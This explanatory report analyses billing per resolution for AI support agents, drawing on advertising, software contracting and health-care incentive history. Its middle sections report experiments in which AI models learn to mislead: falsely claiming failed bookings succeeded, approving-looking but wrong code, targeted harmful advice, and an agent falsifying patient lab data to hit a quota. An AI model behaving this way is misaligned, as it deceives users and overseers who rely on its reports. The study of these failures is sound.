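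Zendesk argues that its check protects clients. In *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, Marshall (2025), a vice president at Zendesk, describes the check's two layers. Fixed rules first confirm that the end user made a genuine request and that the agent handled it alone. The model then assesses whether the agent solved the problem. Marshall criticises other vendors for recording a resolution whenever a short timer runs out.

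Her argument has some force, because a check applied after the silence rule can only remove charges. Suppose 1,000 end users go silent after an answer, and the agent has solved the problem for only 700. A vendor that bills for silence alone charges for all 1,000, so 30% of the charges are for unsolved problems. Adding a model as a grader would help this client, even if the grader were biased and rather poor. If it approved 95% of the solved cases and 60% of the unsolved ones, the vendor would charge for 845, and the share for unsolved problems would fall to 21%.

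The vendor has a conflict of interest in deciding how strict to make the model. If an update led the model to approve 80% of the unsolved cases, the vendor would bill for another 60 resolutions, worth $90 at $1.50 each, without any improvement in the agent. The client would find it hard to tell whether the vendor had made the change to raise revenue or for a good reason, such as to stop the model rejecting short but correct answers. Nothing in Zendesk's announcements suggests that it has loosened the check to raise revenue, and its published wording has become stricter.

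Even an honest grader has limited evidence, because Zendesk's model works from the text of the conversation, like the judges in Advani's study. In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) added a table of the individual tickets behind a client's usage, and Fin lets clients find each conversation they paid for. Clients of either company can therefore check a sample of charges against their own records.

### Why clients may deny a success

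A client that pays per success saves money whenever a real success goes unrecorded. bosbeest suspected that this was why Intercom wouldn't stop billing when a client's staff replied. Cancelling the charge after a staff reply would have been fair to bosbeest, but it would also have let any client avoid paying by having an employee write "Anything else?" after every good answer.

Online advertising faced a version of this problem. Under pay-per-action pricing, an advertiser pays the platform only when someone completes an action on the advertiser's website, such as a purchase. Agarwal, Athey and Yang (2009) point out in *Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising* that the advertiser controls the website and therefore the reports of completed actions. They show how an advertiser can exploit this control when it bids on two actions at once.

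Suppose a hotel bids $100 for each booking and $0.10 for each newsletter sign-up, and the platform expects 1% of viewers to book and 2% to sign up. The platform ranks the advertisement by expected revenue per view, which is 1% × $100 + 2% × $0.10, or about $1, so the hotel beats a rival that honestly offers $0.80. If the hotel doesn't report its bookings, it pays only for the sign-ups, or a fifth of a cent per view. When the platform sees that reported bookings have stopped and lowers its estimate, the hotel can bid $100 for sign-ups and $0.10 for bookings, and report only the bookings.

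Agarwal and colleagues proved that this can be profitable in a simplified auction but didn't measure how often it happened. Google had already dropped its pay-per-action programme when they wrote. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024) reports that platforms now restrict or ban pay-per-action pricing in many cases. The most widely used replacements let an advertiser bid for a sale but charge for the click or the view, which the platform can count itself. Misreporting is a plausible reason for the change, though not necessarily the only one.

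Clients of AI vendors have less control over the count, since the vendor usually keeps the log, but they control many of the settings. For example, an insurer might have Fin collect the details of 500 claims a month before passing them to an adjuster. The insurer pays $495 a month if it writes the handoff into a Procedure. If it can get the same result with a general escalation rule, it pays nothing, because Fin doesn't bill for those handoffs. Some clients will use the escalation rule simply because it is easier.

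Clients, like vendors, gain most when they can change how a conversation is recorded without changing the work done. HubSpot's rules also prevent one way of doing this. If assigning a conversation to an employee cancelled the charge, a client could automatically assign conversations just before the 72 hours ran out. HubSpot therefore ignores such assignments when billing, so it sometimes charges clients whose staff had to rescue a failed conversation. A client could still choose "thank you" as a phrase that triggers a handoff, and conversations with satisfied end users would then count as escalations. This would rarely be worthwhile, because an employee's time is likely to cost more than the $0.50 saved.

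Clients can also respond to outcome pricing by choosing when to use it. Edelman and Lee (2008), in *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction*, modelled advertisers that could pay either per click or per purchase. Those with the most productive websites preferred to pay per click, and those with worse websites per purchase. A support vendor that offered a choice between $1 per conversation and $1.50 per resolution might see the same pattern. A client with clear help articles and an 80% resolution rate would pay $1.20 per conversation on average under the outcome price, so it would choose the flat $1 price. A client with outdated articles and a 40% resolution rate would pay $0.60 on average, so it would choose the outcome price. The vendor's outcome contracts would then go mostly to difficult clients, and it would have more failures to pay for or hide.

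### Why vendors prefer easy cases

Passing hard requests to staff can raise an agent's success rate. Lorikeet, another vendor of support agents, explains on its blog that the rate normally counts only conversations in which the AI took part. A buyer therefore also needs to know what share of conversations the agent takes on. Fin gives both figures for one client, Lightspeed, where the agent takes part in 99% of conversations and resolves 65–72% of them.

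Under a flat fee per resolution, the vendor can lose money by attempting a hard case. Suppose a disputed invoice costs the vendor $0.80 in computing to attempt, and the agent has a 60% chance of resolving it. At $0.99 per resolution, the vendor's expected revenue is $0.59, so it loses an average of $0.21 per attempt and does better to pass the end user to a person. But if an employee's time on the case costs the client $6, the client would much rather the agent tried. Sierra says it distinguishes a simple answer from an issue that would normally take a 20-minute call with technical support. If a vendor also charges more for the harder work, it has more reason to attempt it.

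Outsiders can't easily tell whether a vendor is avoiding hard cases. HubSpot's agent transfers a conversation when its confidence is low, which may be sensible caution. Clients select cases too, since HubSpot lets them choose which conversations the agent handles. NewtonX found that 55% of the businesses surveyed blend the results of their AI and human staff, which makes it hard for them to notice if the agent is handing difficult work to staff.

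Charging for cases where the user leaves without asking for a person can reverse the vendor's incentive. In the invoice example, suppose three-quarters of the people the agent fails leave this way. The vendor collects $0.99 in 90% of cases, 60% from real resolutions and 30% from people who gave up. It expects to collect $0.89 for an attempt that costs $0.80, so it makes money by keeping the end user in the chat. A third of its revenue from disputed invoices comes from disputes the agent didn't resolve.

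## Can a billing metric change what a model learns to claim?

A vendor that charges for recorded resolutions has a reason to judge its agent by them. It may keep whichever version of the agent records the most resolutions, or train the model on conversations that counted as resolved. If users are more likely to leave satisfied after reading "your refund is on its way" than after reading that the refund failed, both methods favour the first message, even when it is false. This can happen without anyone at the vendor intending it, and without the model having any information about billing.

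A model might also know how its vendor earns money and act on that knowledge. *Teaming Up with AI* suggests that agents may absorb their provider's profit motive through training, although it calls their response to incentives unclear. Keeping prices out of a model's instructions and training data could prevent false reports that result from this knowledge, but would not change which answers the vendor's metric rewards.

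### Choosing the version that records the most resolutions

A billing metric can shape an agent even if the vendor never trains a model. Fergal Reid, who leads AI at Fin, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution* that his team tests changes on live conversations because changes that do well on stored ones sometimes fail in practice. The team cares about differences in the resolution rate as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

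Suppose version A of an agent solves 600 of 1,000 cases, and in another 100 the user gives up after getting an answer. Version B solves 590, and 130 users give up. If the vendor counts a case as solved whenever the user leaves without asking for more help, A scores 70% and B scores 72%. The vendor picks B and, at $0.99 per case counted as solved, earns about $20 more per 1,000 conversations, while ten fewer people get their problem solved.

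Fin runs other checks that might catch this. Reid said its tests on stored conversations measure how often a model hallucinates, or makes up information. Anthropic's account of why the company chose Claude models adds answer accuracy and customer satisfaction to the list. These checks would probably expose version B if it had invented refunds, but they would be less likely to if B had given accurate answers that discouraged people from asking again, such as a summary of the refund policy instead of a refund.

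### Fin's Apex models

Fin is the best-documented case of a vendor that also trains on the result it bills for. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025), written before the company renamed itself Fin, describes the resolution rate as the company's main measure of the agent's performance and says that detecting resolutions accurately "directly impacts our revenue".

In 2025, Intercom announced that it would train its own models so that its agent Fin "learns from every successful resolution". It started by training the models that find and rank help articles. The model that writes the answers came from an outside lab until 2026, when Apex 1.0 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 for English chat and email, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*.

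VentureBeat reported that the company trained Apex by reinforcement learning grounded in "real resolution outcomes". In reinforcement learning, each answer a model produces receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fin AI Group lists among its methods a version called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above their average. If the reward depends on whether a conversation counted as resolved, the billing metric directly affects what the model learns.

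In the company's tests, Apex 1.0 resolved 73.1% of issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%. Going from 71.1% to 73.1% means 2.8% more resolutions. Fin was recording almost two million resolutions a week at the time, so that increase would be worth nearly $3 million a year at $0.99 each. The company also said Apex cost about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model. It left its price unchanged, so the savings on computing may have been worth more to it than the extra resolutions.

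Apex 1.0 also hallucinated 65% less than Sonnet 4.6, which is evidence against the worry that training on resolutions makes a model invent more. Fin says that rival agents built on general models have to trade resolution rate against hallucination risk. But the 65% figure is Fin's own, and Fin gives no underlying rates, so the drop could be from 10% of answers to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Because Sonnet is another company's model, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Fin would need to compare Apex with the open-weight model it started from, which Fin has declined to name.

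Fin reports that Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Confirmed resolutions are a better measure than a count that also includes customers who stopped replying. The 8.6% is probably a relative increase, since Fin describes the step from 71.1% to 73.1% as 2.8%. If so, 200 confirmed resolutions per 1,000 conversations would become about 217. Some of the gain could come from getting satisfied customers to confirm more often. Fin also credits a stronger base model, so the new training data may not explain the whole gain.

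Even a confirmed resolution can be false, because a shopper may thank the agent for a refund it never issued. Fin still promotes some products by their overall resolution rate. Roche (2026) reported a 24.5% higher rate for Fin's telephone agent in *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates*.

Fin does not disclose on its product or help pages whether assumed resolutions entered the reward, or how heavily training penalised a false statement. In its 2025 announcement, it said its models would learn from moments when the agent "resolves issues clearly and completely", which could mean the training leaves out doubtful cases. Doyle (2025) explains in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that the training data includes Fin's conversations and the articles it retrieved, but not conversations between end users and the client's staff. If a shopper tells an employee that a promised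 refund never came, the model would not learn from that message.

Errors in classifying feedback could also affect the reward. Intercom trained a small classifier on 900,000 interactions to decide whether an end user's reply was positive, negative or neither. It recognised 91% of the replies that a larger language model had labelled negative. Intercom acknowledged that clients would be charged unfairly if the classifier mistook a bad experience for a good one. If a vendor used the same classifier in training, its agent could also learn to behave in ways that provoke the kinds of complaint the classifier misses. Nothing public shows that Fin does this.

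Other vendors also learn from outcomes. Fini's *Reinforcement Learning* says that feedback from resolved and escalated conversations improves its support agent over time.

### Experiments on training for approval

Two experiments from 2024 show how a flawed reward can teach a model to mislead. Both used models that are now old and small, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how strong the effect is today.

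In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading task, a program that imitated human judgements supplied the reward. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, although a correct solution had to pass every test, an average of 34 per problem. An outcome contract that pays for a software fix once it passes a quick check would create a similar incentive.

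The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and ten programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program. The table covers only problems the models got wrong both times.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
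| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which pushed the students towards running their own tests instead of reading it. Its wrong programs often passed those tests. In one case, an evaluator wrongly judged a trained model's program correct when it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

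When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always teach a model to mislead, and a vendor could avoid much of the problem by checking that results are correct before rewarding them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested something closer to a support agent. Their chatbot tried to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. A second language model played the user and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the error. After a few rounds of training on these ratings, the chatbot learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of booking, or kept asking for details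 as if nothing had gone wrong.

The researchers tried to stop this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often steered users away from making one. A client that penalised only false statements could cause the same shift. If the user then gave up and left, the conversation could still count as a success under a billing rule based on the user's silence.

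In a separate test with therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to give such advice to those users while treating the others normally, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change. If a client reviewed 50 random conversations from a similar population, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none involved the vulnerable 2%.

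The main weakness of this study is that the researchers designed the simulated users. A false answer could win over every booking user, and they all gave their ratings before they could arrive at the airport and find no booking. Real end users may value honesty more. A vendor that waits longer before recording a success, or removes it after a complaint, also gives users more time to discover a false claim before the reward is final.

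Evidence from sales is weaker. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write pitches for electronic products. Simulated customers chose between two pitches for each product, and the models trained on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material.

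El and Zou report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Under the method that produced the sales gain, the Llama model's misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. Under the other, they rose to 2.60%, an increase of about three pitches in a test of 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. The Qwen model's misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, though its sales hardly changed. The clearest increase came in a separate social media task, where Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in the same task, so training for success did not affect the two models in the same way.

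More recent work in customer service suggests that training can improve an agent's service as well as its metrics. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that increased issue resolution by an average of 23.67% in live tests and reduced transfers to staff by 6.6%. An agent could produce both changes by making it harder to reach a person. But the model also scored 78.72 on the researchers' own benchmark, which covers service quality and hallucination, compared with 70.84 for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.58 for GPT-5.2.

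### Agents that know the target

A vendor can also put a target into an agent's instructions without training the agent. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 40 simulated workplace tasks in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. In the 2026 version, 12 models tried each task once under each of two sets of instructions. One set demanded a result, while the other only made clear that a good result mattered. In both, the agent also had to follow ethical, legal or safety rules.

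In one task, MiniMax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualified. It overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the changes "data quality corrections". A client who checked the database afterwards would have found 55 apparently eligible patients, because the agent had altered the evidence as well as the report.

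A panel of language models judged that Grok-4.20 had deliberately broken the rules in 62.8% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. It found no deliberate violations in Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs. The violations included false reports of success as well as other misconduct, such as deleting audit warnings. When asked later, seven of the 11 models that broke the rules judged at least 82% of their own violations to be unethical.

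Every version in the study had a target, so the study cannot show how much of this misconduct the targets caused. Demanding the result made a fairly small difference. Among the 473 pairs of runs in which both versions finished, agents broke the rules 159 times when the instructions demanded the result and 139 times when they did not. The agent's role seemed to matter more in one comparison. Models preparing a journal submission broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, but those doing a very similar statistical task for a grant renewal did so in 4.5%.

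These targets belonged to the organisation using the agent, such as a hospital or a laboratory. The study therefore did not test whether a model would lie to increase its vendor's income. Su's experiments with promised rewards did not settle that question either. The evidence that training can reward false claims is much stronger than the evidence that models make them because they understand how the vendor bills.

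### From the experiments to a commercial agent

Public evidence supports several of the steps by which billing could change a model's behaviour. Intercom tied its revenue to the resolution rate, Reid described using that rate to compare versions, and VentureBeat reported that resolution outcomes shaped Apex's training. Experiments have shown that a similar reward can teach a model to make false claims. It remains an inference that this has happened to Apex or any other commercial support agent.

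Fin could test this by giving Apex and the open-weight model it was built from the same 1,000 refund requests, making the refund tool fail each time, and counting how often each model says the refund succeeded. A client could run a simpler version by connecting Fin to a test copy of the client's payment system that rejects every refund. That would show how often the agent falsely reports a refund, but not whether the training caused it to do so.

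### Why vendors may train against false claims

Vendors also have reasons to train their models to admit failure. Intercom warned that misreading feedback would leave clients dissatisfied and cost it revenue, and Fin says Apex 2.0 "escalates honestly when it can't" answer. Doyle adds that an outside company tests Fin every quarter, but the test areas Doyle lists mostly concern data protection and do not include false claims that a task is complete.

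A vendor can make false claims unattractive during training by adding a penalty to the reward. Suppose a recorded success earns one point, an admitted failure earns zero, and a false claim that the vendor catches loses k points. If the vendor catches a share d of false claims, each one earns an average of

(1 − d) − dk

This is negative only if k is greater than (1 − d)/d. A vendor that catches 10% of false claims would need a penalty of more than nine points, while one that catches half would need more than one point. Vendors can often catch a much larger share, because they can check the refund tool's record before rewarding the model. They therefore have little excuse for rewarding a false claim about a simple refund. It is harder to check whether advice solved someone's problem.

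Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

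OpenAI gave up a planned release, which would be hard to explain if it cared only about short-term revenue. It may have lost little by doing so, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A lab's tests also cannot protect a client from problems that a vendor introduces later. A support company that trains an existing model on its own resolutions has to test the result itself, and it earns less if those tests lead it to reject a version that records more resolutions.

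## How did software contractors report progress under hourly and fixed-price contracts?

Companies bought software work they could not fully inspect long before AI agents existed. A retailer that orders a custom stock-control system sees demonstrations and progress reports, but few of its managers could tell from the code whether the system is nearly finished. Vendors usually charge by the hour or a fixed price for the whole job. Researchers have studied how these contracts relate to vendors' profits and work quality, and have separately studied how honestly project managers report progress.

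### Who pays when a project overruns

Under an hourly (time-and-materials) contract, the client pays an agreed rate for the vendor's hours, so the client bears the cost if the work takes longer than expected. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum for a specified project, and the vendor bears any overrun. Gopal and Koka's *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance* therefore describes hourly contracts as riskier for the client and fixed-price contracts as riskier for the vendor.

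Suppose a vendor expects the stock-control system to take 2,000 hours, and each hour costs the vendor $70. It offers to do the work for $100 an hour or for a fixed $220,000. If the job takes 2,600 hours, the hourly bill rises from $200,000 to $260,000, and the vendor's profit rises from $60,000 to $78,000. Under the fixed price, the bill stays at $220,000 and the vendor's profit falls from $80,000 to $38,000.

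A vendor paid by the hour can gain by padding its hours, either by recording time nobody worked or by doing more than the job needs. It has little reason to declare the job finished early. But it may still overstate progress, because a client told that the system is 90% complete is less likely to cancel, so the vendor can keep billing.

A fixed-price vendor gains by doing less work. Skipping 300 hours of testing would add $21,000 to its profit, whereas the hourly vendor would lose $9,000. If the last payment is due on completion, the fixed-price vendor also has a reason to declare the system complete before it is.

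Clients can take advantage of a fixed price too. The retailer might insist that an extra sales report was always part of the specification, so that the vendor has to build it at no extra charge. *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (Olken, 2008) notes that contracts give limited protection in this industry because each side can blame the other for a delay.

Hourly work resembles per-token pricing for AI agents. Under both, the customer pays for effort, including repeated attempts, and the vendor usually measures that effort. A fixed price resembles payment per completed task, since the vendor absorbs the cost of extra attempts. But a fixed-price contractor that runs into trouble still owes the client a system, so its losses can keep growing. An AI vendor charging per resolution can usually pass a difficult case to a person and lose only the fee and the computing it has already used. Per-seat pricing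 does not closely resemble either type of contract.

### What vendors earned and delivered

A vendor's reputation affected which kind of contract it got. *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) analysed 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote custom software. In the paper's model, some firms are prone to overruns, and new clients cannot easily tell which. Firms prefer hourly contracts, but clients agree to them only if the firm has a good reputation. The model therefore predicts more hourly contracts for firms working for a previous client or a parent company, and for older firms, because firms that fail to win repeat business tend to close.

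Banerjee and Duflo classified each contract as fixed-price, mixed or hourly and related this to the firm's characteristics, controlling for differences between projects and clients. Young firms were more likely to work for a fixed price, according to the results Olken reproduces. Reputation was also related to how firms and clients split the cost of overruns after renegotiating, so the original contract did not always determine who paid. The data came from the firms' chief executives, senior staff and project managers, who may have been inclined to blame clients for delays.

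*Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal et al., 2003) examined 93 projects by a leading Indian vendor. A later correction by Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues gives the split as 55 fixed-price and 38 hourly contracts. Hourly contracts were more common when the client's requirements were uncertain, the project was large or the vendor might run short of staff, all of which would make a vendor wary of promising a price.

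Offshore vendors also earned higher profits on average from hourly contracts. This is a little surprising, because a vendor would normally want a higher profit for taking on the risk of a fixed price. The gap could come from padded hours or from vendors underbidding to win fixed-price work. The researchers measured profit and did not check whether the hours were necessary.

Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects*, asked whether vendors should prefer hourly contracts for every project, given that these contracts were more profitable on average. They used data on 93 projects by a leading Indian vendor. Their switching regression estimates what drives profit separately under each type of contract and adjusts for contracts not being assigned at random. Without that adjustment, a difference between hourly and fixed-price projects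 could be mistaken for an effect of the contract.

*The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, a study of 100 projects at a leading Indian vendor, argues that fixed-price projects end up with higher quality than hourly ones and reports strong support for its main predictions. This evidence does not fit the simple prediction that fixed-price vendors cut corners. The paper's explanation is that the vendor puts its better-trained staff on fixed-price projects, where mistakes cost it the most. Hourly clients would then get the weaker staff, much as a client paying by the token may get a cheaper model than it expected.

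Some of this difference could also come from how companies choose contracts. Kalnins and Mayer found that companies preferred hourly contracts when they could not easily estimate costs beforehand or measure quality afterwards (summarised in Fitoussi and Gurbaxani, 2012, *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*). If hourly projects tend to be more difficult, they may turn out worse under any contract. Outcome pricing for AI agents has likewise spread furthest in customer support, where results are easiest to define.

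Trust between client and vendor helped whichever side bore more of the risk. In Gopal and Koka's data on 105 projects by one Indian vendor, closer working relationships were associated with higher vendor profits only under fixed-price contracts and with higher quality only under hourly ones. A client paying by the hour may therefore depend more on the vendor's goodwill for good work. But these studies of offshore projects cover few vendors, so their results may partly reflect those companies' habits. They also measured profit and quality, so they cannot show how often vendors padded their hours or declared work finished too soon.

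### Passing the agreed tests

A fixed price works only if both sides can agree on when the job is done. They often settle this with acceptance tests, which the software must pass before the client accepts it. On longer projects, the client may also pay in stages as the vendor reaches milestones. For the $220,000 stock-control system, the client might pay $44,000 at signing, $66,000 after approving the design and $110,000 when the software passes its acceptance tests.

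Milestone payments help the vendor pay its staff and give the client a chance to stop a failing project early. They also reward the vendor for declaring each stage complete as soon as it can. If the design milestone requires only a document, the vendor can collect $66,000 for a plan that leaves the hardest questions unanswered.

Software can pass every agreed test and still fail in use. Suppose the retailer's contract lists 150 tests, which the vendor runs with one user and a tidy list of 500 products. The vendor truthfully reports that the software passed them all, and the retailer makes the final payment. The software then goes live in 40 shops with 80,000 products, some of which staff have entered twice, and it freezes whenever several shops update their stock at once.

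This can happen without bad faith, because the two sides may write the tests before anyone has used the system, and the retailer may not know that its records contain duplicates. But a fixed-price vendor that notices the duplicates during the project has a reason to keep quiet, since every extra week of work reduces its profit. An hourly vendor has a reason to report them, because the client will pay it to fix them. Hourly pay can therefore encourage honesty about defects even though it discourages fast work.

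The language models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two easy tests faced an incentive much like the fixed-price vendor's.

### When clients add more measures

A client can try to close such gaps by measuring more of the vendor's work. In 2005, Fitoussi and Gurbaxani surveyed senior technology executives about 55 contracts for outsourced IT services. The executives came from 42 companies, 14% of the 291 approached, and most of these companies were among the largest in the United States. The contracts were long-term arrangements to run all or part of a client's computer systems, so they covered more than a single piece of software.

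The executives used five-point scales to rate how important each goal was and how far the vendor had met expectations. They also listed the performance measures in each contract. The most common was a reduction in IT costs, which appeared in 65% of contracts. The quality of IT services appeared in 47%.

For each extra point of importance a client gave quality relative to cost, the odds that its contract measured cost savings fell by about a third, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only the measurable part of a job.

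Clients that put more weight on quality also used more measures, but contracts with more measures scored lower on meeting quality expectations. Across 52 contracts, each additional measure was associated with a score 0.096 points lower (standard error 0.045). The average score was 3.16, and five extra measures would correspond to a score about half a point lower.

Fitoussi and Gurbaxani explain this result by how a vendor can game a measure. If the client times how quickly the vendor handles requests, the vendor can take shortcuts that reduce quality. If the client surveys certain users, the vendor can favor them at the expense of everyone else. A second measure makes the first harder to game, so the vendor may score lower on each even if its work improves overall, which would disappoint a client that expected top scores on both.

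The survey cannot show that extra measures cause dissatisfaction. Clients may add them to contracts they already expect to be difficult, and 52 contracts are too few to rule out many other explanations. The survey also did not compare hourly with fixed-price pay or check whether vendors reported their results honestly.

Good scores can mislead even when they are reported honestly. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani say that vendors' executives often describe exceeding the agreed service levels on many measures and still leaving the client unsatisfied. Measures can also omit important goals. Xerox's contract with the IT company EDS had detailed measures for many goals but none for some that were harder to define. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had invested too little in the work those goals required.

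### How project managers report bad news

During a project, the client relies on status reports, which compare the budget, schedule and features with the plan. Many organisations reduce these to a colour, with green for a project on course and red for one in serious trouble. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* distinguishes error, where a manager misjudges the project, from bias, where a manager deliberately reports a better status than they believe is true. Both can affect the same report. For example, a manager might mistake a red project for a yellow one and then report it as green.

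Biased reports appear to be common on risky projects. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), as summarised in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), estimated that 60% of reports on high-risk projects are biased, with about 40% too positive and 20% too negative. These figures came from a simulation based on the views of a few risk experts and 56 project managers, so they are much less certain than a comparison of real reports with the true state of each project would be.

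A manager might write a pessimistic report, exaggerating a problem to get more time or money. A vendor on an hourly project could do the same to justify more hours.

Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers about how selectively they reported to the executives above them. Optimistic bias made reports less reliable, and projects with better reporting tended to perform better. The executive's power, the quality of the executive's communication and the manager's trust in the executive affected selective reporting. The study came closest to separating vendors from employees by recording whether the manager and executive worked for the same organisation, which had an indirect effect.

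Neither study compared hourly with fixed-price contracts. In most of the earlier work that Keil and colleagues review, researchers asked people how willing they would be to report bad news. They found that factors including time pressure, organisational culture and who was at fault affected this willingness. The studies suggest that people often report that projects are going better than they are, but cannot show which way of paying a vendor makes this worse.

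Overstatement can also begin on the client's side. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes the 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov, a $630 million US health insurance website. Testing time was short, some requirements changed less than two weeks before the launch, and the site failed for many users when it opened on 1 October. Some lawmakers accused both the contractors and the government of hiding the problems, saying Congress had heard as late as September that the work was on track. An outside consultancy had given a clear warning in March, and some senior White House officials had heard about its report in April, so the contractors' pay cannot fully explain what Congress heard.

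Closer supervision does not always produce more honest reports. Keil and colleagues studied nine IT projects in one US state, interviewing 95 people, including some of the vendors' staff, and found that checking can backfire. However, a survey of 91 professionals working on government systems found that biased reports were more likely on large, important projects and on those with weak controls, which would seem to favour more checking.

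An independent state board reviewed these projects. The state could not release money to a large project without the board's approval, which the board could withdraw. On some projects, the team came to see the board's questions as unfair and useless to the work, so it became defensive in its reports. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and asked for more information, which made the team more defensive. The board audited all nine projects, so the researchers could not compare these teams with similar unaudited ones. But a team whose funding depended on the board's approval had an obvious reason to fear honestly reporting a red status.

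## What happened when governments and companies paid contractors for results?

A fixed-price contract pays a software vendor for delivering a system, whether or not the system helps the client much. Governments have gone further and rewarded clinics, training centres and councils according to what happened to the people they served. These contractors usually kept the records that determined their rewards, as most AI vendors that charge by outcome do. In several cases, researchers later compared the records with other evidence to estimate how much of the reported success was real.

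### Real improvement and misreporting in Maine

In the early 1990s, the state of Maine tied its funding for addiction treatment to results. The state reviewed each organisation's performance once a year and could then make its contract more or less favourable (Carlo, Benson and colleagues, 2020, *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*). Because clinics earned no fee for individual recoveries, their incentive was closer to that of an AI vendor trying to keep a client than to that of one paid per resolution.

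Performance improved under the new contracts, according to Commons, McGuire and Riordan (1997). More clients had given up or cut down on drugs and alcohol by the time they left treatment, and clinics that relied heavily on state money delivered more of the treatment they had promised. But these results came from admission and discharge reports that the clinics' own staff had filled in, and the new contracts gave the clinics a reason to want those reports to look good.

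*Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care* (Lu, 1999) presents a method for distinguishing better treatment from misreporting by clinics. It treats a patient's true outcome as a latent variable, which cannot be observed directly but affects several things that can be measured. Some of these measures are the clinic's own reports, but at least one must be objective, meaning that the clinic cannot change it by changing what it writes down. A real recovery should show up in both kinds of measure, while misreporting affects only the clinic's reports.

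In simplified form, the contract changes the reported outcome by T + M, where T is the true effect and M is the effect of changed reporting. It changes the objective measure by λT, where λ is how strongly that measure responds to real recovery. An analyst who can estimate λ from how the measures move together can calculate T, then subtract it from the reported change to get M.

Suppose reported abstinence rises by 12 percentage points after the contract begins, while the share of patients arrested for drink-driving falls by 2 points. If arrests normally fall by 1 point for every 4-point rise in true abstinence, about 8 points of the improvement are real and the other 4 come from reporting. (These numbers are invented.)

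Lu found evidence of gaming in Maine, and it held up in most alternative versions of the analysis. The method works without inspectors or a perfect measure of recovery, but it needs an objective measure that the clinic cannot influence, and the link between that measure and recovery must stay the same after the contract starts. If the police had begun making fewer drink-driving arrests for reasons unrelated to recovery, the calculation in the example would have overstated how much the clinics' patients recovered.

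A later study, *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment* (Lu and Ma, 2006), used a more direct method. It compared what clinicians told the state with patients' medical records for about 700 treatment episodes between 1990 and 1995. Clinicians tended to exaggerate the addiction at the start of treatment and understate it at the end. A patient who cut down from 15 drinking days a month to 10 might appear to have gone from 20 to 5. Clinic staff also wrote the medical records, so the comparison could miss a lie that appeared in both places. Carlo and colleagues report that both this study and Lu's earlier one found more gaming under the performance contracts.

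Clinics may also have improved their scores by treating easier patients. Shen (2003) compared outpatients funded by the state agency with a control group of Medicaid patients. The share of agency-funded patients in the most severe category fell by 7 percent after the contracts began, while the share among Medicaid patients rose by 2 percent. Shen concludes that the contracts gave clinics a financial reason to prefer less severe cases.

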